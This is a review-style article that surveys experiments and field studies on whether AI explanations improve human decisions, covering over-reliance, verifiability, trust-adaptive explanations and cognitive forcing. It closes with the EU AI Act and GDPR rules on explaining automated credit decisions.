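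An AI can be accurate enough on average for its explanations to help, but not accurate enough for some patients. Xu and colleagues noticed that their AI had trouble with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in an image. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of ordinary moles but only 40% of unusual ones, and one patient in ten has an unusual mole. If written explanations have the same effects as in the experiment, they raise accuracy by 3.7 points for patients with ordinary moles and lower it by 2 points for the rest. The average gain is about 3 points, so a clinic that looked only at the average would not notice that explanations had lowered accuracy for patients with unusual moles.

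Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is very confident. They estimate that this would be worth more than always showing them, but they did not test it with users. The approach would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. People might also learn that a missing explanation means the AI is unsure, and that could be more useful than the explanations themselves.

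## Do people use explanations when the stakes are real?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were online workers or students who lost little by being wrong. A loan officer has more at stake, but her workload, bonus and manager can also affect whether she reads an explanation, whether she wants to know what it contains, and whom she blames if the loan goes bad.

### Reading the explanation

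Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared several forms of explanation in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that many participants barely looked at them. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, as in the team's study of trust, both before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted toward it, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

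To check whether people read the explanations, the researchers also hid an instruction in one of them to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. That figure probably exaggerates how inattentive they were. The instruction came with the easiest case, in which everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed, so nobody needed an explanation. Some people may also have read the instruction but been unwilling to give an obviously wrong answer.

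People took only about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them. This is partly sensible, since an explanation of advice you already agree with will seldom change your decision, but it leaves shared mistakes undiscovered. In the earlier example of 100 applications, the officer and the software agreed on 60 and were both wrong about 10 of those. If she reads explanations only when she disagrees with the software, she misses any sign of those 10 mistakes that the explanations might contain.

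People were right 75.1% of the time when they made the final decision in under two seconds, and 66.8% of the time when they took more than twenty. Hard cases probably take longer, so this doesn't mean that reading explanations does harm. But many of the cases were evidently easy enough to decide at a glance.

When the AI contradicted their first choice, people switched 42.9% of the time (48% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong). The text, bar chart and highlights all contained the same information, but the form of the explanation seemed to matter a great deal. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart, while highlights made no clear difference. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

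The comparison between forms of explanation has two weaknesses. The effect of the text is imprecisely estimated, and could plausibly have multiplied the odds by anything from about 2 to 22. The groups with texts and bar charts also took part in a second round, in which the researchers used a different AI of the same accuracy, so the form of explanation was not the only difference.

### Paying people to be right

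People might pay more attention if mistakes had consequences for them. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any of the difficult questions they were asked. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident.

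Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people seek and follow the advice less. They also answered more accurately and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. These experiments concern advice, not explanations. If the advice is always wrong, following it less will improve accuracy, but with software that is right 80% of the time, the same caution could lower an officer's accuracy. So money can change how much people rely on an AI, but these results don't show that it makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

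The pay needed to keep people checking an AI's output also rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers spend nearly all their effort on work that needs no correction. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon on this problem.

Suppose a proper check takes effort that an officer values at £5 and always reveals any error, and the bank pays a bonus only for errors caught. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least £50 per error if one recommendation in ten is wrong, and £500 if one in a hundred is. According to Bastani and Cachon, an organisation may then rationally accept occasional failures, put off adopting better AI, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. An explanation that made checking quicker would reduce the effort, but only for officers who still had a reason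 to check.

### Explanations that people avoid

People may also have a motive not to look. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers and decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans issued by a private US lender. An AI predicted the risk of default. When explanations revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. (The explanations that highlighted gender in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, raising overrides by 4.5 percentage points, according to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*.)

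But participants whose bonus depended on repayment tended to seek the predictions and avoid the explanations. According to a summary of the research by the D^3 Institute at Harvard, about 80% of all participants chose to see the risk scores, while only about 45% chose to see explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness audits, people paid according to repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip explanations than people with neutral pay.

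Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. An officer who doesn't know that the software marked a woman down for being a woman can refuse her and collect the bonus without feeling guilty. The gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, and it also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. Laziness could also lead people to skip explanations, but it wouldn't account for these changes, because it would apply whatever the explanations contained.

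Experiments that show everyone an explanation can therefore overstate its effect in a workplace where people have to click to open it. Chan's participants reacted to evidence of bias when they saw it, but those with a financial interest in the AI's recommendations tended not to look. People might look more or less often in a real bank, because an officer who could be held liable for discrimination has more reason to find out about it, but also more reason to be able to say she didn't know.

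In a secondary experiment, Chan found that people also undervalued explanations for a reason unrelated to conscience. The explanations complemented information that only the participants had, and they improved accuracy. Chan attributes the undervaluation to a failure of *contingent reasoning*, which means working out in advance what you would do in each possible situation.

In the overtime example, the officer would refuse the recommended applicants who depend on overtime if she could identify them from an explanation. She might still conclude that explanations are worth nothing to her, because recommended applicants usually repay and an explanation wouldn't change her decision to approve the typical one.

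This is a problem for any bank that lets its officers decide which explanations to open. They will choose based on how much they expect to learn, and they may underestimate this.

### Who is responsible for the decision?

An officer who sees the decision as partly the software's may feel less need to check it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested whether explanations encourage this attitude. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The model was 98% accurate on its test data, so the researchers tampered with its inputs until half its advice was wrong. About half the participants also saw SHAP scores. On average, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so they would have done better without the advice.

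After the task, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The explanations made people feel they understood the AI better. Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how this feeling was related to harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Path from feeling that one understands the AI to harmful switches | Effect (standard deviations) |
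|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

On this account, understanding the AI's reasoning helps people resist wrong advice, but it also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible, and these two effects together outweigh the benefit. Helpful switches showed no comparable pattern.

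The researchers randomised only the explanations. They collected the ratings after the decisions, so people who had often followed the AI may have called it competent and responsible to justify what they had already done. The published correlations imply that people randomly given explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches out of 12 and 0.1 more helpful ones than people without them, and either difference could be due to chance. Trust and assigned responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups either. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanations trigger it.

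But people can also treat an AI's reasons as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from correlations. Each practitioner analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

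On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not quite statistically significant. When participants had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

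A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the agent must have caused the difference in choices. But every participant heard arguments along with the agent's preference, so the trial can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the preference. Both options were defensible, so the participants were not over-relying on wrong advice. The result matters most to people who review decisions later, because a sensible justification that a loan officer files under her own name may have come from the software.

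### A field experiment on funding proposals

The most realistic randomised test took place at MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for social enterprises with up to $1 million in funding. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 72 people affiliated with the programme and 156 other screeners judged whether 48 real proposals on health equity were good enough for the next stage. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, or a recommendation with written reasons.

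The experiment produced 3,002 decisions, and the team's conclusions have changed from one version to the next.

| Version | Advice compared with no AI | What the reasons added |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 draft | Screeners rejected proposals more often, by 9 percentage points | They followed advice on subjective criteria more often, by 12 points, but not advice on objective criteria |
| 2025 conference paper | Decisions improved with or without reasons | More compliance but no better decisions |
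| 2026 version | Decisions improved only without reasons | More compliance, especially with rejections, and more good proposals rejected |

The 2024 draft gave a fairly hopeful account. Screeners can check objective criteria against the proposal, while subjective ones, such as originality, are matters of opinion. Written reasons swayed screeners on the subjective criteria, where they had little to check the reasons against, and experts were as susceptible as the others. The data on mouse movements and clicks were somewhat encouraging, because screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective grounds for rejection overrode it more often, particularly when it gave reasons. The draft treats this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But the researchers did not randomise clicking, so screeners who already doubted the AI may have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to overrule it.

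By 2025, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*) described the reasons as a threat to oversight. Screeners agreed with the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent, and there were signs that the reasons led them to reject promising but unconventional ideas. The 2026 version goes further, arguing that written reasons suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation, because people rely on the text instead of checking (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*).

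A summary of this version by the technology company Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time, whether or not its recommendations came with reasons. Screeners who worked without AI matched its recommendations 54% of the time by coincidence. If those figures are right, most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. The reasons seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed.

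In every version, the reasons made people more compliant, and no version reports that they improved decisions. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so this is good causal evidence about written reasons in this kind of work. It is less certain whether explained advice was better than no advice, because the 2025 and 2026 versions report different results. In the 2026 version, the improvement was significant for advice without reasons but not for advice with them, which doesn't prove that the two kinds of advice differ.

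In the 2026 version, "better" means only that decisions matched the judgement of a panel of four experts more often, and those experts could be wrong about which projects would succeed.

Whether extra rejections do harm depends on the decision. In the loan example, the bank would accept losing up to four good customers to avoid one default. In the first round of a competition, letting a weak proposal through takes some reviewers' time, while rejecting a strong one may end its chances. An explanation that makes people more willing to reject could therefore help a bank and harm a competition, even if its effect on overall accuracy were the same in both.

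### What staff do with systems already in use

Researchers who observe a working hospital or government office learn things that a two-week experiment can't show, such as the habits people develop around a tool. They usually can't say what caused those habits, because nobody assigned the tool or its explanations at random.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The AI's results often contradicted the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. In two departments, they generally did not let the results influence their final judgement. In the third, they consistently used the results, and had developed ways of questioning them and comparing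 them with their own findings.

All three departments used opaque tools, so a lack of explanations alone can't account for the difference between them. The radiologists' own checking practices may account for it, but the departments also differed in their tasks and tools. We can't tell from the study whether radiologists in the other two departments would have used the AI more if it had given reasons.

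Stronger evidence comes from a software fault at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a time the software miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

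Nobody chose which scores would be wrong based on what staff were likely to do, so this is closer to an experiment than ordinary observation. It suggests that experienced people can catch some of a model's errors without an explanation of its reasoning. The staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that did not depend on the score. But the fault was in the inputs, and staff may be much worse at noticing when a correctly calculated score is misleading.

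Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed workers who used the same tool. How much they relied on it depended on what they knew about a family, what they believed about the tool, and pressure from the organisation. They also knew that the tool estimated the chance that a child would end up in foster care within two years, while they were trying to judge whether the child was in danger now. A faithful explanation of the score would have helped them understand the longer-term risk, but their decision depended largely on the immediate danger.

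## Which explanations and procedures help people catch AI errors?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could catch some wrong risk scores because they had evidence that did not depend on the score. An explanation might work the same way if it gave people something they could check themselves. Researchers have also tried to change how people use advice, for example by making them wait before deciding, or by replacing the recommendation with arguments for and against each option.

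### Answers that are easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's advice. In one example, an AI states whether there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether that is true. If the AI gives only its answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze, and solving the maze makes the advice pointless. If the AI also draws a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. They can accept every answer that passes this check and solve only the other mazes themselves. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person.

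The path doesn't have to show how the AI found its answer, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. A sentence quoted from a trusted source lets people check a factual answer in the same way. If an AI says that a bridge opened in 1932 and shows the line in an encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the date without knowing anything about the AI.

Most advice is harder to check than a path through a maze. Even in the maze, seeing that a path crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path works. A heat map on a hotel review shows what influenced the model, but the reader still has to judge whether the review is fake. A loan officer can verify that an applicant missed a payment, but not that the applicant will default.

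Fok and Weld reviewed 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In the five tasks where they judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's predictions and confidence scores without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they count reasons for answers to law school admission questions as unverifiable, although a careful reader can often check an argument about a text.

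*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* describes the same idea as a trade-off between effort and benefit. Accepting advice takes no effort, so people will check it only if checking is easy enough or a right answer is valuable enough. Suppose the loan officer needs 20 minutes to assess an application without help. If checking the software's reasons takes 18 minutes, the explanation saves her little time, and she may accept the recommendation unchecked. If it takes two minutes, she has much less reason to skip the check. This could explain many of the disappointing results with other tasks. For instance, adding up the calories in a list of ingredients is about as much work as estimating them from a photograph.

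Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers. Participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but as the mazes became harder, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only predictions. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to check. Over-reliance also fell when right answers earned more money. In the last study, explanations were worth more money to people when the mazes were hard and when the explanations were easy to understand.

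### Two kinds of difficulty

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the maze studies, because it found that explanations helped only with easy decisions. The researchers asked 200 people to choose which of five professions a short biography described. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers rated each biography's difficulty from 0 to 1 by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. The difficulty was 0.2 if 84% gave the same answer and 0.6 if 52% did.

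People with highlights accepted wrong predictions less often than people without highlights on the easiest biographies. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and it seemed to reverse on the hardest ones.

The contradiction disappears once we separate tasks that take a lot of work from tasks where the right answer is unclear. A large maze takes more work than a small one, but it has a clear answer, and a drawn path saves most of the work. A biography that could describe either a professor or a psychologist takes no longer to read than any other, but highlighting words in it can't help the reader decide which it is. Applications close to the bank's threshold are unclear in the same way, so the officer can spend an hour on one and still not know whether the software is right.

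This result warrants caution for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues analysed only cases in which the AI was wrong, so the highlights may also have made people reject correct predictions more often. And when they compared each group's decisions with those participants had made without AI, the influence of wrong advice did not differ significantly with and without highlights at any level of difficulty.

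### Can an explanation help if nobody can check the answer?

Hullman and colleagues reject verifiability as a general condition. They argue that it covers only what an explanation directly reveals about the right answer, and not what people can learn by combining the explanation with the prediction and the facts of the case. A summary of a model's accuracy that is the same for every case gives people little information about any one case. It can still be more useful than a detailed explanation if it leads people to rely on their own knowledge when the model is weak.

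The overtime example supports this objection. The officer can't verify that a particular applicant who depends on overtime will default, and 18 of the 25 repaid, but refusing all 25 still raised the bank's result. In the experiment on demand forecasts, a list of the algorithm's inputs also made people more accurate, although they couldn't use it to verify any single forecast.

Fok and Weld say that verification is a matter of degree, so they could argue that the 72% repayment rate partly verifies the case for refusing. But if all useful information counts as partial verification, their claim becomes true by definition and can no longer be used to predict which explanations will help.

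The claim works better as practical advice than as a general rule. The officer has to know how often such applicants repay to benefit from the overtime explanation, and participants in experiments rarely have comparable knowledge. Someone who can check an answer immediately doesn't need those statistics.

### Law questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit from written explanations in any of these experiments. In the study, 80 science and engineering students each answered ten questions from the US law school admission test, with four options per question, and were paid for each one they got right. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5, another saw explanations by human experts, a third saw ChatGPT-5's probability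 for each option, and the fourth saw only the answers.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students can't have produced the last row just by following the AI more often, because that would have lowered the share of its mistakes they corrected. That share rose from 22 of 80 decisions to 38 of 80. Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations were also the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Their advantage in accuracy over each other group was clearly significant. Their advantage in correcting mistakes is less certain, because the paper reports exactly the same test result for both measures,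 which looks like a copying error.

The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing shape in a grid from eight options. Of 100 students, those who worked alone got 24.6% right, and those who saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between the forms of support. Students with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for students with probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. In a smaller study, 27 students answered three times: before any advice, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% before any advice, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation.

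Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit law questions because the questions are also in words, while readers have to translate a written explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. They acknowledge that the experiments also differed in other ways. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explained the puzzles, and the probabilities were less useful for the law questions, where ChatGPT-5 was often very confident in wrong answers.

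The explanations also covered different options, which may matter just as much. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the model to explain the option it selected as best, but for the law questions they asked it to explain every option briefly, including how each related to the argument. So a student who saw a wrong recommendation could probably also read a comment on the right answer. If so, the experiment is better evidence for laying out all the options than for explaining a recommendation. The students may also have needed help with the language, since the researchers required good English but did not test it.

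A simple rule did better on the puzzles than any group of students. It accepted the AI's answer if the AI's probability for it was more than 10 percentage points higher than for the next most probable option, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have raised the accuracy of students who had seen probabilities from 60.5% to 69.5%. Cohen and colleagues calculated this from answers the students had already given, so they have not shown how people would behave if they knew such a rule was in use.

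### Making people stop and think

People can't benefit from an explanation they don't read, so some researchers try to slow them down with *cognitive forcing*, procedures that keep people from accepting advice right away. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these, including making people answer before they saw the AI's advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only if they asked.

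*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports that these procedures reduced over-reliance but also made people follow less of the AI's right advice. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, reports that they did not improve overall performance compared with ordinary explained advice. They therefore seem mostly to have made people follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. If a forced pause makes the loan officer 10 percentage points less likely to follow any recommendation, she will on average reject 2 more of the 20 wrong ones, but also 8 more of the 80 right ones.

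Participants also performed best under the procedures they liked and trusted least. This is a serious cost for a bank, because officers who dislike a step in the process may learn to click through it. (The evidence on answering first is mixed in any case, as the experiments on skin disease and student dropouts showed.)

### Matching explanations to people's trust

A pause or an explanation might help more if people got it only when they were likely to make a particular mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on laypeople who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

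The doctors' trust ratings predicted their next decision. When their trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and a *counter-explanation*, giving reasons the answer might be wrong, when their trust was above 8. Their measure of inappropriate reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of right advice that they rejected, counting only cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI. It falls by as many percentage points as discernment rises.

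When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced it by 19% to 36%. Showing either kind all the time worked less well. Supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, which may have helped, but people who always saw them had to wait too, so the wait alone probably can't explain why showing them selectively worked better.

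The method also worked in a 60-person test with a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was low or high, discernment rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points and accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

In another test, a ten-second pause when people's trust in the AI was high reduced over-reliance and, unlike the procedures that applied to everyone, also improved accuracy. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

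The headline figure of 38% is the best result from three settings and covers only moments of low trust. Comparing these moments between groups could also mislead, because explanations can change trust, so one group's low-trust moments may involve different people or harder problems than the other's. The gains were generally smaller across all cases in which people initially disagreed with the AI.

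A bank would have trouble copying the method. Its officers would have to rate their trust after every application, because Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from people's behaviour and none worked well. Participants also learned the right answer each time, and feedback may itself help people use explanations. An officer might also object to software that picks its arguments to counteract her attitude. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

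### Evidence without a verdict

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed a more radical change called *evaluative AI*. The software would show the most likely options and give evidence for and against each, instead of recommending and justifying one. The person would choose which options to explore. A doctor might learn that diseases A and C are both plausible and then ask for the evidence against A. Miller expected this to fit how people make decisions better than a recommendation does.

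Kornowicz tested part of this proposal on 375 people in Germany. They saw 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, about each of four real people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Some worked alone, while others got the AI's estimate, its evidence for and against, or both. The evaluative group could click to open the evidence.

Kornowicz scored each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person did earn more than the median and 0.64 if they didn't, while an estimate of 50% always scores 0.25.

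| Support | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200 |
| The AI's estimate | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 |
| The AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The evaluative group had the worst average, but with only four estimates per person, the differences between the groups could be due to chance. People who had evidence took longer than people who had only the AI's estimate, but did not do measurably better. About 63% of the evaluative group opened both kinds of evidence every time.

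The "evidence" in this experiment consisted of SHAP scores, which a program sorted into positive and negative and a language model put into words. These scores describe how the AI used the 20 facts that participants could already see. They don't offer a new way to check the answer, so the experiment is a weak test of Miller's idea. Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which a similar design did improve decisions. Participants in that experiment sorted houses into three price classes and saw some of the evidence without having to ask for it.

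In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. As evidence from outside the model, they could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

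| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

People could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and explanations made no significant difference to this. Explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so they may have saved people some work without making their decisions worse.

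Participants named the documents more often than anything else as the basis for their decisions. But everyone could open them, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved discernment. The results do suggest that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. In earlier studies, people clicked on links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In this experiment, though, the researchers had picked relevant documents and told participants to consider them reasonably reliable, which spared people much of the work of real fact-checking.

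### Better judgement or just more or less reliance

The explanations of every option in the law questions have the strongest evidence of improving people's judgement, because students who saw them accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Explanations matched to people's trust also seem to help them tell right answers from wrong ones, though this is less certain. Showing people a drawn path through a maze reduces over-reliance, and it should not make them reject right answers, because a correct path is easy to recognise.

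Requiring everyone to pause, or to give their own answer first, mainly makes people follow the AI less often. That is worth doing where wrong advice is common or especially harmful, but it would remove much of the value of an accurate system. Highlights helped on easy biographies, but nobody has shown whether they did more than make people rely on the AI less.

Parts of a loan application are easy to check. If the software links "missed payment" to the entry in the credit file, with the name and date of birth next to it, the loan officer can see in seconds if the entry belongs to another customer. The officer must still judge whether the remaining facts justify a 62% chance of repayment.

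## What are transparency and explanation for if the decision stays the same?

Suppose the loan officer reads the software's reasons, checks the credit file and refuses the applicant, as she would have done without the reasons. The explanation has not improved the bank's result, but such explanations may still help the applicant dispute the refusal, a regulator examine a year's worth of refusals, or the developer find out what the model has learned.

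| Purpose | What mainly serves it | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | An explanation, and transparency about the data used | Applicants get wrong refusals overturned more often than they would without the information |
| Getting a different decision next time | An explanation, usually a counterfactual | Applicants who make the suggested change are approved |
| Auditing | Transparency | Auditors find faults that are really there and raise few false alarms |
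| Finding faults in a model | Interpretability, or explanations that the developer can test | The repaired model does better on new cases |
| Scientific understanding | Interpretability | Researchers correctly predict how the model will behave in situations they have not yet examined |
| Respect for the person affected | An explanation | The person learns the real reasons in terms they can follow, and can answer them |

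Auditors can find bias in a model without understanding how it works. Arcuschin and colleagues needed access to a language model to show that it favoured loan applicants from minority religions, but they did not have to understand how it worked.

### What a refused applicant needs

If the missed payment belongs to another customer, the applicant needs to know that the bank counted a missed payment against her. She can then reply that she never had that card, which neither the officer nor the software could have known. A counterfactual could be true and still hide the mistake. If the letter says only that £5,000 more income would have led to approval, she may look for better-paid work instead of correcting her credit file.

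An applicant who really did miss a payment can't undo it, so the £5,000 figure is more useful to her. But if the bank has refitted its model by the time she reapplies, the new model may turn her down at the higher income too.

A regulator could test whether explanations help people contest decisions by collecting some refusals based on errors and some sound ones, then counting how many of each kind applicants challenge with and without an explanation. Belton and colleagues ran a similar experiment on credit decisions and found that people who saw how the algorithm weighed their data were less likely to challenge a faulty refusal. Explanations that fail to help officers may therefore not help applicants either.

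Information can also be useful long after the decision. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives people good reasons to accept its output, from an accountable one, which lets them assign blame if the output is wrong. A log of what the software recommended and what the officer did helps with accountability even if nobody reads it for two years.

### Laws that inform the overseer

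The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes creditworthiness assessment (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

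Both articles assume that information changes what an overseer does. If a bank gave its officers everything on the list and they still followed the same wrong recommendations, the bank might have complied with the law, but the law would not have reduced the risk to applicants. The experiments on over-reliance suggest this could easily happen. An officer can know that people tend to defer to software and still not know which recommendation to reject.

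Neither article applies to lending software yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the EU AI Act's *Article 113* now sets 2 December 2027 as the date from which these duties apply to the uses in Annex III. The original date was 2 August 2026. According to the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays to technical standards and to national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. (An EU law can be "in force" before its duties are enforceable, a distinction that Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.)

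The delay may matter for longer than 16 months. Legal 500 points out that high-risk systems already on the market before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that buys its software in 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore avoid both articles for as long as it keeps that software.

### Laws that inform the person affected

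Other provisions are for the applicant, and they can succeed even if the officer changes no decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. When Gyevnar and colleagues wrote in 2023, lawyers still disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

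The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

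In effect, the Court required an explanation rather than an interpretable model. A clear and faithful account of a neural network's output might satisfy the ruling, but publishing the model's weights would not. According to the Court, the explanation is meant to let people use their right to express their view and contest the decision.

This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a bank may reply that an officer made the final choice. That reply doesn't always succeed, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. If an officer really weighs each case, however, the right may not apply.

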